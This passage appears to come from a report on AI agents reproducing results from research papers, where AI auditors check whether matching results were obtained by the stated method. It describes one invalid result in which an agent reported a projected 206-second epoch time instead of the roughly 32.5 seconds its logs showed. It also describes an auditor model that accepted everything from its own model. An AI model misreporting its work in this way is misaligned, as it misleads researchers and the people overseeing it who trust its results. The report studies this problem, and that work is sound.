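Overall, the Codex auditor rejected 9.5% of the matching results and the Claude auditor rejected 4.7%, so a matching result doesn't prove that the agent followed the method. The Claude auditor ran on Opus 5, which may be why it accepted everything from that model, though it also accepted nearly everything from Sonnet 5.

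Two people checked 818 results from eight of the papers and found 39 invalid ones. Codex had caught 31 of these and Claude 24, and each had wrongly rejected only four valid results. In one of the invalid results, the agent reported 206 seconds for a training epoch, a projection from part of the data, but the logs showed about 32.5 seconds. Both numbers were within the accepted range, so a checker could find the substitution only in the logs.

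That project also tested doing this work before the agent starts. An agent prepared a package for each paper, with repaired code, a tested environment, launch scripts and a guide to the settings. Other agents then tried to reproduce the same results from the packages. Codex rejected only 1.0% of their matching results, and the average success rate across the four models rose from 76.4% to 92.6%. Each package cost about $140 in model fees, which is little for a researcher who plans hundreds of experiments with one repository. But a package can pass on a wrong setting or a bad repair to everyone who uses it. In the first round of tests, 813 failures became successes and 136 successes became failures.
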